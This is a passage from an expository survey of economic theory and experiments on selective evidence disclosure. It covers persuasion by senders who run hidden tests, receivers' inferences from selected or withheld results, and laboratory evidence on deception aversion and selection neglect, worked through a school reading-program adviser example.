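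If the public test reveals whether the program is good, the adviser sells to three schools with probability 1/6 and earns 0.5 on average. He earns more with a lenient test that a good program always passes and a bad one passes 40 percent of the time. Half of all programs then pass. After a pass, she believes the program is good with probability exactly 1/3, so she equips two schools, and he earns 1 on average.

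The sender's commitment payoff is 1. No test can give him more, because the receiver's beliefs must average 1/6. Her belief can therefore be 1/3 at most half the time. It can be 2/3 at most a quarter of the time, which would give him only 0.75.

### Proving that nothing is missing

Suppose the adviser can also run three private tests, and the officer knows it. He can prove that he is hiding nothing by running all three and showing her the results. The tests need not be informative. He could use a test that every program passes, since its only purpose is to use up one of the tests whose results he could have hidden. Once he has shown all three, she can interpret the public test without allowing for hidden results.

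Dai and colleagues prove that if the receiver knows the capacity, the sender earns the commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The sender need not run the empty tests, but always having the option to run them guarantees him at least that payoff.

If the receiver is unsure of the sender's capacity, only a sender with the highest capacity she considers possible can prove that his report is complete. If there is no highest possible capacity, no sender can prove this.

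### The effect of one spare test

Suppose the adviser has either one spare test or none, with equal probability. After the lenient public test, the officer's belief is 1/3 and she is ready to equip two schools. An adviser with a spare test can find out for certain whether the program is good. If it is, which happens a third of the time, he shows her the proof and sells to three schools. If it is bad, he says nothing and still sells to two. He sells to 2.33 schools on average instead of two.

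The officer will expect this. After a pass, silence could mean that the adviser had no spare test or that his spare test went badly. Her belief after silence is therefore

(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 0.2,

which is below 1/3, so she buys nothing. An adviser with no spare test has disclosed everything he knows, but he sells to no one because he cannot prove it.

The adviser would not accept this outcome, since he can choose a different public test or show an empty private one. Dai and colleagues give a formula for the most he can earn in examples of this form. If p is the chance that he has no spare test, the most he can earn here is the larger of 1 − p/2 and 3/4 + p/4.

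| Chance that he has no spare test | Most he can earn | Share lost of the difference between commitment and full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 10% |
| 33% | 0.83 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.88 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.98 | 5% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

When p is below 1/3, the adviser keeps the lenient public test. If he has a spare test, he runs an empty one and shows it, and the officer equips two schools. If he shows nothing, her belief is still 1/3, but she equips two schools only half the time. If she did so more often, an adviser with a spare test would use it to try for a belief of 2/3 instead. This would succeed half the time and sell to three schools, and he could stay silent if it failed. If silence were worth more than 1, he would earn more than 2 on average, which is better than showing an empty test. The whole loss therefore falls on the adviser with no spare test.

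When p is above 1/3, the adviser does better with a stricter public test. If p is 1/2, he uses one that a bad program passes 25 percent of the time instead of 40, and the officer's belief after a pass is 4/9. If he has a spare test, he then runs one that a bad program passes 40 percent of the time. If the program passes again, he shows the result, her belief rises to 2/3 and she equips three schools. If it fails, he says nothing. Her belief after silence is exactly 1/3, so she equips two. She knows that some silent advisers are hiding a failure, which lowers her belief, but the stricter public test raised it enough beforehand to keep it at 1/3.

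The officer gains from not knowing the adviser's capacity. Under the commitment test, her belief never exceeds 1/3, where she is indifferent between equipping two schools and none, so the test doesn't benefit her. Under the stricter test, her belief sometimes reaches 2/3, where buying is clearly worthwhile. In this example, the adviser loses at most a third of the difference between his payoffs under commitment and full disclosure, but Dai and colleagues show that with other numbers he can lose almost all of it.

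### Credible beliefs

The spare test was useful to the adviser because good news could raise the officer's purchase from two schools to three. Dai and colleagues call a receiver's belief credible if the sender does at least as well under it as he would by revealing any state that the belief leaves possible. In the example, a belief of 0 is credible because the officer is already certain that the program is bad, and beliefs of 2/3 or more are credible because she already equips three schools. All beliefs in between are non-credible.

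If the officer had only two options, to buy or not, this problem would not arise. The best public test would either lower her belief to 0 or raise it just high enough for her to buy, and no further news could improve on a purchase. The same holds in Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example of a prosecutor and a judge who can only convict or acquit.

Dai and colleagues have three main theorems. They assume throughout that one test is uniquely best for a sender who can commit.

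The first theorem applies when states and actions can be ordered so that the sender always wants a higher action and a higher state makes higher actions more attractive to the receiver. If the best test leads only to credible beliefs, the sender can earn the commitment payoff in some equilibrium, whatever the receiver believes about the sender's capacity. If the test leads to even one non-credible belief, the sender falls short of that payoff by at least a fixed amount in every equilibrium for a range of receiver beliefs about his capacity. This range includes the belief that all capacities from 0 up to some number n are equally likely.

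The proof compares senders whose capacities differ by one. A sender with one more test can copy the other's strategy, use the extra test to learn the state, and disclose the result only if it helps. If the officer's belief were 1/3 whenever the program was good, each extra test would therefore be worth at least 1/6, the chance of selling to one more school. Nineteen extra tests would then add more than 3, the most a sender can earn. So if many capacities are likely, the senders cannot all leave the officer with that belief.

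The second theorem does not need states and actions to be ordered. It applies if, in some state, the sender would rather reveal the state than accept any belief the best test produces there. The sender then gets less than the commitment payoff in every equilibrium if the receiver assigns each of enough different capacities more than a minimum probability. The school example meets the condition on states if the officer's initial belief is below 1/3, because a good program then always leads to a belief of 1/3 and a sale to two schools. If her initial belief is between 1/3 and 2/3, the best test sometimes raises it to 2/3 when the program is good. The adviser would then gain nothing by revealing the truth, so only the first theorem applies.

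According to the third theorem, if the receiver is sufficiently sure of the sender's capacity, some equilibrium gives the sender a payoff arbitrarily close to the commitment payoff. The top and bottom rows of the table are examples.

Uncertainty about capacity does not always lower the sender's payoff, even when a belief is non-credible. In another example from Dai and colleagues, the receiver's initial belief is 3/8. Her action is 0 at beliefs below 1/4, 2 from 1/4, 3 from 1/2 and 3.5 from 3/4. With probability 2/3 the sender can run one private test, and otherwise he can run none. Under commitment, he does best when her belief is equally likely to end up at 1/4 or 1/2, which earns him 2.5.

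He can reach this without an informative public test. If he can run a private test, he chooses one that a good product always passes and a bad one passes 60 percent of the time, and he shows the result only if the product passes. Her belief after a pass is 1/2. Silence could mean that he had no test or that the product failed, so her belief after silence is exactly 1/4. Proof that the product is good would raise her action only from 3 to 3.5, so he gains more from a test that good and bad products can both pass than from one that reveals the truth. This works with one possible private test but not if she thinks many capacities are likely.

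These theorems concern the best equilibrium for the sender, but others may be much worse for him. If his capacity has no upper limit, there is always an equilibrium in which he reveals the truth in the public test and earns only the full-disclosure payoff, which is 0.5 in the school example. If he tried anything else, the officer would assume the worst that the evidence allowed. Dai and colleagues explain that she can always suspect one more hidden result, however many he has shown.

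An officer who is almost certain of the adviser's capacity, but cannot rule out any number, might therefore pay him close to 1 or only 0.5. Rules such as the truth-leaning one do little to narrow this down, and both outcomes remain possible if each test has a small cost. Dai and colleagues leave open whether another rule could eliminate one of them.

### Proof that the receiver did not expect

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, the sender runs all his tests in private, and the receiver knows only that he can run at least one. Arieli and Stewart show that he can still earn the commitment payoff in some equilibrium if she has a punishing action. This is an action that she would choose under some belief and that he does not prefer, in any state, to the actions he would get under commitment. Such an action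 always exists if he cares only about what she does.

To get this payoff, he can repeat one test as often as his capacity allows and show only the best result. Repetition makes a pass easier to obtain, so he compensates by choosing a stricter test. In one example, a product is good with probability 1/2, and a customer buys it only if her belief that it is good is at least 3/4. A sender who could commit to a single test would use one that a bad product passes a third of the time. If instead half of all senders can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on, they use a test that a bad product passes only a fifth of the time. Across all senders, a third of bad products pass at least once, so the customer's belief after seeing a pass is again 3/4. It would be 5/6 if each sender could run this stricter test only once.

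Dai and colleagues would accept this example, because beliefs of 0 and 3/4 are both credible when the customer can only buy or refuse. They disagree about cases like the school example. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be able to run one or two private pilots. If he uses a pilot that a bad program passes about 30 percent of the time and shows a pass whenever he has one, the officer's belief after a pass is 1/3, and the adviser earns 1 on average.

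An adviser with two pilots could instead use one to learn whether the program is good and, if it is, show the officer the proof. To prevent this, the officer has to respond to the proof by buying nothing, as though she had concluded that the program was bad. Arieli and Stewart's original result allows this response because it uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which doesn't restrict what she believes after a report she never expected to see.

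Dai and colleagues keep the usual rule that the officer's beliefs must respect hard evidence, even in a report she did not expect. She therefore has to believe the proof and equip three schools. Advisers with two pilots will then show her proof whenever they can, and an ordinary pass no longer supports a belief of 1/3. Dai and colleagues have a strong case, because it is hard to see why a rational officer would conclude from a proof that the opposite was true.

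In a revised version of the paper, Arieli and Stewart (2026) respond to a related objection, that an unexpected choice of test should not in itself tell the receiver anything about the state, because the sender knows nothing about the state when he chooses his tests. They answer that the choice may still change her view of how many tests he could run, and so of what he may be hiding. They also point out that the requirement to respect the evidence matters only because their sender can design conclusive tests. If every test result left at least a small chance of each state, the two kinds of equilibrium in their paper would be the same.

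This reply has some force because few real pilots are conclusive. But it requires the officer to be very suspicious. If she sees overwhelming evidence for the program and still refuses to buy, she must believe that the adviser is hiding even stronger evidence against it. She can believe this if she thinks he could have run any number of tests. If she knows the maximum number he could have run and he has shown that many results, the equilibrium that Dai and colleagues use requires her to take the results at face value.

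The 2026 version of Arieli and Stewart's paper narrows the disagreement. It also covers receivers who respect the evidence, and shows that the sender can still earn the commitment payoff if the receiver has a suitable punishing action for every set of states that the evidence might leave open. If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, this condition is equivalent to the credibility condition of Dai and colleagues. The condition holds, for example, when a consumer investigates how much a product is worth to him and shows some of the results to a monopolist. If the monopolist sees unexpected evidence, she can charge the highest value it allows, which leaves him with no gain.

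The weaker kind of equilibrium does not always give the sender the commitment payoff either. Arieli and Stewart also consider a sender who, with some probability, has no tests at all. If he cares only about the action, he can earn the commitment payoff only if, in every state, the commitment test leads to his worst outcome with at least this probability. In the school example, a good program always sells to two schools under commitment, so the chance of the worst outcome is zero when the program is good. The adviser therefore cannot earn 1 if there is any chance that he has no tests.

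When the sender's preferences depend on the state, a result can mean the reverse of what it seems to mean. In one of Arieli and Stewart's examples, the state is high or low with equal probability, and the sender wants the receiver to lean towards the truth without becoming too sure of it. The receiver knows that the sender has three tests. He uses one to learn the state and designs the other two to each give a "high" result 42 percent of the time in the high state and 58 percent in the low one. If the state is high, he shows a "high" result whenever he has one, which is two thirds of the time. If the state is low, he shows one only when both tests give it, which is a third of the time. After seeing a "high" result, the receiver believes with probability 2/3 that the state is high, whereas taking the result at face value would give 0.42.

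### Results that he must report in order

Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, considers a sender who can run as many tests as he likes. To show a result, he has to show every earlier one, but he can stop reporting at any point and hide the later results. Jiang's fund manager, by contrast, could leave out only his earliest weeks.

Lou's example is an assistant professor who wants a raise. The dean believes that his research is good with probability 1/5. She gives a small raise if her belief reaches 2/5 and a big one if it reaches 4/5, and these are worth 1 and 1.2 to him. With commitment, he would choose a test that good research always passes and bad research passes 3/8 of the time. He would pass half the time and get a small raise, so his average payoff would be 0.5.

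Without commitment, a professor who passes will secretly run a second test that reveals the truth. If it goes well, he reports both results and gets the big raise. If it goes badly, he reports only the pass. The dean therefore cannot assume that a professor who reports only a pass ran only one test. She can if bad research passes the first test only 1/16 of the time, because a pass then earns the big raise and he gains nothing from a second test. By Bayes' rule he passes this test a quarter of the time (Lou gives 40 percent, which does not fit the test) and earns 0.3 on average, compared with 0.24 if he revealed the truth.

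Lou calls beliefs that survive this temptation "additional-learning-proof". With two states, they are the same as the credible beliefs of Dai and colleagues. The sender's best equilibrium payoff is the most he can earn using only these beliefs. In the school example, the adviser would have to bring the officer's belief to either 0 or at least 2/3, and would earn 0.75. He earned 1 when the officer knew his capacity, because he could then prove that he had stopped testing. With unlimited tests he can never prove this, even though the reporting rule keeps him from hiding an early failure.

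In equilibrium, the sender in Lou's model gains nothing by hiding results. He influences the receiver through his choice of what to find out. Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a sender who can learn in private about a state with two possible values. If he can prove at least some news that is better than the receiver's initial belief, she learns everything he has learned, and he can persuade her only by remaining ignorant of some things.

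Escudé also finds that the receiver learns the most under a rule of evidence that lets the sender prove only that the state is certainly good, and nothing weaker. Partly favorable results are then useless to the sender, so he finds out the truth. In the school example, the adviser would earn 0.5 under such a rule, and the officer would always know whether the program was good.

A sender who plans only one test may still hide a bad result by claiming that the test produced nothing. In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin 2023), as in Dye's model, the sender gets evidence only some of the time, but here he also designs the test. If evidence is unlikely enough, he chooses a pass/fail test that reveals only whether quality is above a threshold. As the test becomes more reliable, the threshold either only rises or only falls, depending on whether the receiver can see which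 test he chose.

### When tests cost money

If tests cost money, a sender may run more of them when the receiver cannot see how many he runs. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) shows that the sender is strictly worse off when his research effort is hidden. He has to do more research, and in equilibrium he discloses everything he finds.

For example, suppose that the adviser earns an amount equal to the officer's belief, which starts at 0.5, and that a test costing 0.1 would reveal the truth. If she can see whether he runs the test, he doesn't, because he would pay 0.1 and her belief would still average 0.5. If she can't see and assumes he ran no test, he could run one secretly and show only good news, which would earn him 0.75 on average, or 0.65 after paying for the test. So she expects him to run it and treats silence as bad news. He then has to run it, because otherwise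 he would earn nothing, and he ends up with 0.4 on average.

The officer learns the truth in this case, and the adviser pays for it. If a rule required him to disclose every result, silence would prove that he had run no test. He would then save his money, and her belief would stay at 0.5. Henry concludes more generally that mandatory disclosure can do harm by discouraging extra research that can benefit society. Henry also identifies cases where the sender does withhold evidence, which make mandatory disclosure more attractive.

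According to Arieli and Stewart and to Dai and colleagues, the sender in Felgenhauer and Schulte's *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014) pays for a series of tests, each with two possible outcomes, and then shows whichever results he likes. There is no fixed cap on the number of tests, so their price limits how many he runs.

The cheaper a test is to repeat, the less often bad products must pass it for a customer to trust a single pass. In the example of the customer who buys only if her belief is at least 3/4, suppose that a sale is worth 1, each test costs 0.1, and a bad product passes a third of the time. A good product always passes, so a sender whose product fails once knows it is bad. But another attempt has a one in three chance of winning the sale, so he keeps testing until the product passes. Every sender can then show a pass, and the customer learns nothing from it. If a bad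 product passed less than 10 percent of the time, he would give up after the first failure, and she could treat a pass as the result of a single test.

Private testing can also help both parties. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied an agent who can test a product's safety and a decision maker who chooses whether to keep or withdraw it. They would agree if they knew whether the product was safe, but the decision maker needs stronger evidence of safety to keep it. Herresthal finds that the agent gains from private testing if and only if the decision maker is sufficiently inclined to keep the product. The decision maker can gain as well, depending on how far the two disagree.

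Suppose the district already uses the reading program, and the officer believes with probability 0.7 that it is good. She would keep it if her belief were at least 0.65, and the adviser would keep it at anything above 0.2. He can run up to two pilots at no cost, each of which comes out favorable with probability 0.8 if the program is good and 0.3 if it is bad. If she sees every result, one unfavorable pilot lowers her belief to 0.4, or to 0.64 if the other pilot is favorable. She would therefore drop the program after any unfavorable result. The adviser would still want to keep it at 0.4 or 0.64, so he runs no pilots.

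If the sender can test in private, he runs both pilots and reports them only if both are unfavorable. The receiver's belief that the program is good then falls to 0.16, and both want to drop it. If he reports nothing, her belief rises to 0.81 and she keeps the program. She drops the program in about 18 percent of cases, and 84 percent of those programs are bad. Both are better off than if she had insisted on seeing every result.

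An earlier version of the paper gives a different condition. In that version, Herresthal finds that if the two parties' preferences differ enough, the decision maker does at least as well when the adviser tests in private as when she can watch the tests.

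## How people send and read selected evidence in experiments

In the models so far, senders hide whatever hurts them and receivers correct for it exactly. Laboratory experiments put people, usually students, in both roles and pay them according to how well they do. Most senders show their best items, and receivers trust a favorable item less when they know it came from a larger pool. But receivers correct too little, and a few senders give up money to avoid misleading them.

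### One number, shown or hidden

The simplest experiments give the sender a single item that reveals the state exactly. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), the sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it or says nothing. The sender earns more when the receiver guesses higher, and the receiver earns more when her guess is closer to the number. By the unraveling argument, any sender with more than a 1 should show it, and the receiver should read silence as a 1. About 95 percent of senders with a 4 or a 5 showed their number, but those with lower numbers often stayed silent. Receivers guessed too high when the sender was silent, so a sender could earn more by hiding a low number.

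The receivers knew that every sender had a number, so uncertainty about N cannot explain this result. Farina and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that found too much concealment, including field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades.

In experiments on cheap talk, where senders can make any claim but can't prove it, senders usually reveal more than theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006) attribute this to a dislike of lying. By contrast, people seem to communicate less than theory predicts when they can prove what they say.

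Farina and colleagues argue that the contrast comes partly from the design of the experiments. If one item reveals the state exactly, the theory predicts that the receiver learns everything, so any departure from the prediction must be too little communication. Their own experiment uses noisy items, for which the theory predicts that the receiver learns only part of the truth, so senders can communicate either more or less than predicted.

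### Two urns and four letters

The experiment involved 414 students at Columbia University and New York University in 2023. Half were senders and half were receivers, and they kept their roles for 30 rounds but changed partners after each one. In every round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew N balls from it, replacing each ball before the next draw. Every ball carried one of four letters.

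| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of balls in the red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of balls in the yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |
| Correct belief in red after one random ball | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The sender saw the urn's color and all N balls, and could show the receiver up to K of the balls. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red, from 0 to 1. The sender earned 100 points times that guess, whatever the urn's color. The receiver won either 100 points or nothing, and a more accurate guess gave her a better chance of winning, so she did best by reporting what she believed.

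K was 1 or 3, and N was equal to K, 10 or 50, making six combinations. Each student played only one combination and knew both K and N. After every round, both players saw the urn's color, all the balls the sender could have shown, the report, the guess and their earnings. In many combinations, senders became more selective and receivers more skeptical over the session, so Farina and colleagues analyze only the last 15 rounds.

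The next table gives the main results. Senders' informativeness is how much a receiver would have learned if she had responded perfectly to these senders' behavior. The following column gives its value in the equilibrium where senders show their K best balls. The last two columns describe receivers' actual guesses.

| K | N | Share of places filled | Senders' informativeness | Predicted | Informativeness of actual guesses | Average excess in guesses (points out of 100) |
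|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 12.1 |

### What the senders showed

When senders could show everything, they left about a third of the places empty. Some of this is consistent with equilibrium, because if receivers read an empty place as a D, a sender does equally well by showing a D or hiding it. But hiding only Ds would have left at least 78 percent of the places filled when K was 1 and 73 percent when K was 3, so some senders must have hidden better letters too.

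Senders almost stopped leaving places empty once they had more balls (N) than places in the report (K). A sender with ten or fifty balls usually had enough good ones to fill every place, so he only had to choose which to show. With A counted as 4, D as 1 and an empty place as 1, the average grade of a report with K = 1 rose from 2.31 when N was 1 to 3.63 when N was 10. A sender who picked balls at random would have averaged 2.50.

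In all six combinations, however, reports were less favorable than predicted. When senders had fifty balls and could show only one, nearly all of them had an A to show, even those with a yellow urn. The predicted average was therefore 4.00, but the students averaged 3.61, so at least 13 percent of reports did not show an A. About a quarter of all senders followed the equilibrium strategy in each of the last 15 rounds, and 56 percent did so in at least 12 of them.

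These departures made the reports much more informative than predicted when N was 50. A single ball chosen from fifty should in theory be almost worthless to the receiver, but senders' informativeness fell only from 0.46 to 0.38 as N rose from 1 to 50, and the fall was only weakly significant. With K = 3, informativeness dropped sharply, from 0.82 with ten balls to 0.39 with fifty, but was still above the predicted 0.22.

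### Senders who avoid deceiving

To find out which senders were responsible, Farina and colleagues compared each sender's reports with the equilibrium reports. They measured the difference in average grade separately for red and yellow urns and used a standard clustering method to sort the senders into three groups.

The largest group showed its best balls whatever the color of the urn. A second group did so only when the urn was red, and often showed its worst balls when the urn was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. They could not lie, since every ball was genuine, but they seem to have been unwilling to show A balls that would make a yellow urn look red. The third group mostly fell between the other two or followed no clear pattern.

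With K = 3, deception-averse senders made up 9 percent of the senders when N was 10 and 17 percent when N was 50. When N was 10, they earned 32 points a round, compared with 60 for the largest group. At the experiment's exchange rate, that difference would come to about $10 over a whole session, in which the average student earned about $30. When N was 50, they earned 51 points a round and the largest group earned 65.

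The two percentages correspond to only three senders out of 33 and six out of 35, so some of the difference in earnings may reflect how often senders happened to draw a red urn. Farina and colleagues also had to choose how many groups the method would sort senders into. But the same kind of sender appeared in all six combinations, and the results were similar with two or four groups and with other ways of describing senders' behavior.

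Deception aversion may not explain all the additional information. With K = 3 and N = 50, informativeness within the largest group was 0.48, more than twice the predicted value, although these senders were supposed to be close to equilibrium. Part of this excess may be due to chance, because in a small sample a report that only one or two senders used can look like a perfect sign of the urn's color.

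Deception-averse senders differ from the honest expert in Dziuda's model, who reports every argument he knows. These students chose what to show so that the receiver would guess correctly, which they could do because they knew the color of the urn. An adviser with only one study does not know the true quality of the program, so he may not realize that a favorable result is misleading. With fifty balls, knowing the urn's color matters little, because the balls almost always reveal it.

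### How receivers responded

Receivers understood that a larger pool calls for more skepticism. With K = 1, their average guess after an A was 0.82 when N was 1 and 0.64 when N was 50. The correct belief for a ball drawn at random is 0.82. But 0.64 is too high for N = 50, because in equilibrium almost every sender with fifty balls can show an A, and the correct belief is 0.50. Some senders were averse to deception, which made an A somewhat stronger evidence than it would be in equilibrium. If every report other than an A had come from a yellow urn, the informativeness of 0.38 would imply a correct belief of about 0.57.

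Farina and colleagues also compared reports with the same average grade. With K = 1, raising N from 1 to 50 lowered receivers' guesses by 17 points out of 100, when it should have lowered them by 26 given how senders behaved. With K = 3, raising N from 3 to 50 lowered them by 28 points instead of 43. In both cases receivers made about two thirds of the correction they should have made.

Their guesses were too high on average in all six combinations, but the size of the error depended on the report. When N equaled K and the sender filled every place, there was no selection to correct for, and guesses were 5 points too high with one ball and 3 points too low with three. The second error was not statistically significant. When the sender showed nothing, guesses were 10 and 15 points too high. When the sender chose a full report from a larger pool, they were 5 to 12 points too high.

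Mistakes about selected balls were therefore about as large as mistakes about hidden ones, but receivers had many more chances to misjudge selected balls. Only a third of reports were empty when N = K = 1, while every report was chosen from a large pool when N = 50. Farina and colleagues therefore consider selection the greater source of distortion, although most earlier research on disclosure focused on concealment.

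The errors also kept receivers from using some of the information senders revealed. With K = 3, raising N from 3 to 10 increased senders' informativeness from 0.73 to 0.82, as the theory predicts. The informativeness of receivers' actual guesses rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, which was not a significant change.

### Some receivers take reports at face value

Farina and colleagues explain these errors by assuming that a fixed share of receivers are naive and the rest respond correctly. Naive receivers hold the face-value belief, which treats the balls they see as though the sender had picked them at random and draws nothing from an empty place. Selected and hidden balls therefore both make them too optimistic, but a complete report does not mislead them.

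The next table compares the excess in the experiment with the excess that would result if, for illustration, 30 percent of receivers were naive. The observed figures in the last two rows cover all full reports in those combinations, and most of those reports contained only As.

| Report | Correct guess in equilibrium | Naive guess | Excess if 30% are naive | Observed excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
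| Nothing, N = K = 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Nothing, N = K = 3 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 15 points | 15 points |
| One A chosen from 50 balls | 0.50 | 0.82 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Three As chosen from 50 balls | 0.53 | 0.99 | 14 points | 11 points |

The match is close for such a simple account, but not in every case. With K = 3 and N = 10, the same 30 percent would produce an average excess of about 11 points, but the students' excess was about 5. The account also predicts no error for a single random ball, but receivers guessed 5 points too high. Real receivers probably differ in how far they correct, rather than falling into two types.

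Psychologists and economists already knew the second half of this pattern as selection neglect, the failure to allow for how a sample came about. Most of that research studied people making decisions alone, whereas here people knew that someone else had chosen the sample to influence them. Ispano's *Selective disclosure* describes the same bias as "all you see is what there is". Senders in Ispano's experiment also selected imperfectly and withheld some favorable evidence. Farina and colleagues later merged that study with their own. They also report very similar conclusions from a second design, which had more than two states but only two kinds of signal.

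### Would mandatory disclosure help?

The usual remedy for concealment is mandatory disclosure, which in this experiment would mean requiring the sender to show exactly K balls. When N is larger than K, this rule would change almost nothing, because senders already show almost as many balls as allowed and could still choose which ones to show.

When N equals K, the rule would force senders to reveal bad balls, but it would also stop deception-averse senders from hiding misleading good ones. Suppose N and K are both 1, and 18 percent of senders hide any A they draw from a yellow urn. After seeing an A, a receiver who knows this should raise her probability that the urn is red from 0.82 to 0.85. If senders must show every ball, the correct probability is 0.82 again.

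Mandatory disclosure would have slightly reduced what receivers who respond perfectly could learn, from 0.46 to 0.44 with one ball and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three. Real receivers might still gain, because they would no longer have to interpret silence.

Farina and colleagues simulated both effects for N = K = 1. They used the average behavior of the three groups of senders (55, 18 and 27 percent of the total) and drew receivers' guesses from distributions fitted to the data. Without a disclosure rule, the simulated informativeness was 0.32, close to the 0.31 in the experiment. Forcing every sender to show his ball left it at 0.32 if receivers kept responding to each letter as before. Informativeness rose to 0.34 if their average response to each letter became correct but individual guesses stayed equally variable.

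The benefit is modest even under the more favorable assumption, and it would be smaller if more senders were deception averse. The simulation covers only the simplest case, with one ball and a sender who knows the color of the urn. If senders knew only what their evidence showed, hiding it could not be informative in this way, and the case for mandatory disclosure would be stronger.

Another possible remedy is to require senders to show more items. Farina and colleagues conclude from their theory and data that a larger K always helps the receiver. The data clearly support this for N = 10, where the informativeness of actual guesses rose from 0.26 with one ball to 0.62 with three. For N = 50, it fell from 0.23 to 0.15. The fall was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that these receivers benefited from seeing three balls instead of one.

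### Selected evidence compared with random evidence

Two other experiments instead compared evidence that a sender had selected with evidence that came up at random. In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), a persuader tried to get a decision maker to approve a project. The persuader had private information in some treatments but not others, and could use it to choose what evidence to provide. The decision maker faced either another person or a robot. Her responses to a robot are easier to interpret because she does not have to guess how another student will behave.

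Degan and colleagues based their experiment on Di Tillio and colleagues' model of clinical trials, in which a researcher can manipulate the choice of subjects, who receives the treatment, and which results to report. They found, as predicted, that the possibility of manipulation hurt a decision maker who initially leaned against approval. It did not hurt one who leaned towards approval or was roughly neutral.

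*Benign vs. Self-Serving Information Reduction* (Brown and Fragiadakis, 2019) also examines whether people understand the difference between a sender who leaves something out by chance and one who does it for his own benefit. Farina and colleagues note that neither experiment varies N or K. The experiments can therefore show how people respond to selection, but not whether people correct more when the sender has more to choose from.

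Jin and colleagues tested whether people understand what a sender's silence implies, and Degan and colleagues tested how selected evidence affects decisions. Of the four experiments, only the urn experiment measured responses to concealment and selection on the same scale and varied the size of the pool of evidence to see how those responses changed.

### What changes when receivers do not know N

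The students always knew N, the number of items the sender had. Farina and colleagues extend the theory to the case where only the sender knows N, but they don't test it in an experiment. They assume that N is always larger than K, the number of items the sender can show. If K is one, every sender has at least two items, so a sender who shows nothing must be hiding something, whereas in Dye's model that sender may have no evidence.

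The experiment therefore cannot show what people assume about N when nobody tells them, or whether a report changes that assumption. It also cannot show whether senders would hide more if receivers could not tell a hidden ball from one that never existed. Senders who dislike deceiving others might then behave differently, because leaving out a bad ball would mislead the receiver about the size of the pool as well as the color of the urn.

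A small change to the design would test this. The experimenter could give half the senders one ball and the other half fifty, let each sender show one, and tell receivers only that the two sizes are equally likely. If every sender shows his best ball, the correct belief after an A is 0.57. It would be 0.82 if the receiver knew the sender had one ball, and 0.50 if she knew he had fifty. A face-value receiver would guess 0.82 in every case, as she does when she knows N. Careful receivers would face a harder problem, because they would have to work out that nearly four in five As come from senders with fifty balls.

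The experimenter would also have to decide what receivers learn afterward. In the urn experiment, receivers saw the sender's whole pool after each round and could compare it with the report. A purchasing officer rarely sees the studies her adviser left out, so she has less opportunity to learn how selective he is. For this reason alone, people outside the laboratory may make less than the two thirds of the correction that students made.

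In the online appendix to *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2025) document a related experiment with American and Chinese subjects on how disclosure works when people may be unaware of something relevant. Being unaware that an item could exist is more extreme than being unsure how many items there are, because someone who has never thought of an item cannot be suspicious about its absence.

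Another experiment comes closer to testing the inference receivers must make when they don't know how much evidence a sender has. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* (2025) compares senders who can disclose one attribute with senders who can disclose two. Those with two revealed more unfavorable information, because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they showed only one. Receivers did not become more suspicious. They failed to see that a sender's decisions about the two attributes were connected.

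Investors in Shin's model must make this kind of inference when they use the manager's successes to estimate how many failures he is hiding. The subjects in this experiment had the simpler task of inferring one attribute from the other, and they did not do it even though they knew there were two. People who must also estimate how many items exist would probably do worse, although there is little direct evidence on this.

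## Opposing senders and registers of tests

Correcting for selection, however carefully, does not let an officer recover a particular study that her adviser left out, but she may be able to get it from someone else. An adviser who sells a competing program gains by showing her the failures that the first adviser hides. If advisers must list each study in a register before anyone knows its result, she can also see which studies to ask for.

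### A rival with the same file

Milgrom and Roberts examined whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, as is commonly believed. They concluded that competition is not generally enough if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

If both advisers hold the whole file, the officer cannot end up with a wrong estimate in equilibrium. If her estimate were too high, the rival would gain by handing over everything, and if it were too low, the first adviser would. With grades of 2, 2 and 0, the first adviser shows the 2s, the rival shows the 0, and the officer arrives at the true average of 4/3. She only has to read a complete file correctly, and does not need to know how many studies exist or suspect anyone of hiding them.

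The argument works only if every hidden item is held by someone who would gain from showing it. This condition can fail when the advisers' interests are not fully opposed. If both programs require expensive teacher training, neither adviser will bring up a study of what the training costs. The condition can also fail when the only person who holds a study wants to hide it.

Disclosure costs can also weaken competition between senders. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that a sender who faces such a cost may reveal less because another is likely to reveal more. Suppose an adviser's study puts the program's quality at 0.7, the officer estimates 0.5 if he stays silent, and showing the study costs him 0.15. If he is her only source, showing it gains him 0.2, so he does. If someone else will reveal the quality half the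 time, her estimate will average 0.6 even if he stays silent. Showing the study now gains him only 0.1, so he keeps quiet. They also find that the receiver can even be worse off with more senders. If hiding evidence is costly instead, more disclosure by one sender encourages more by the other.

### Files that overlap only in part

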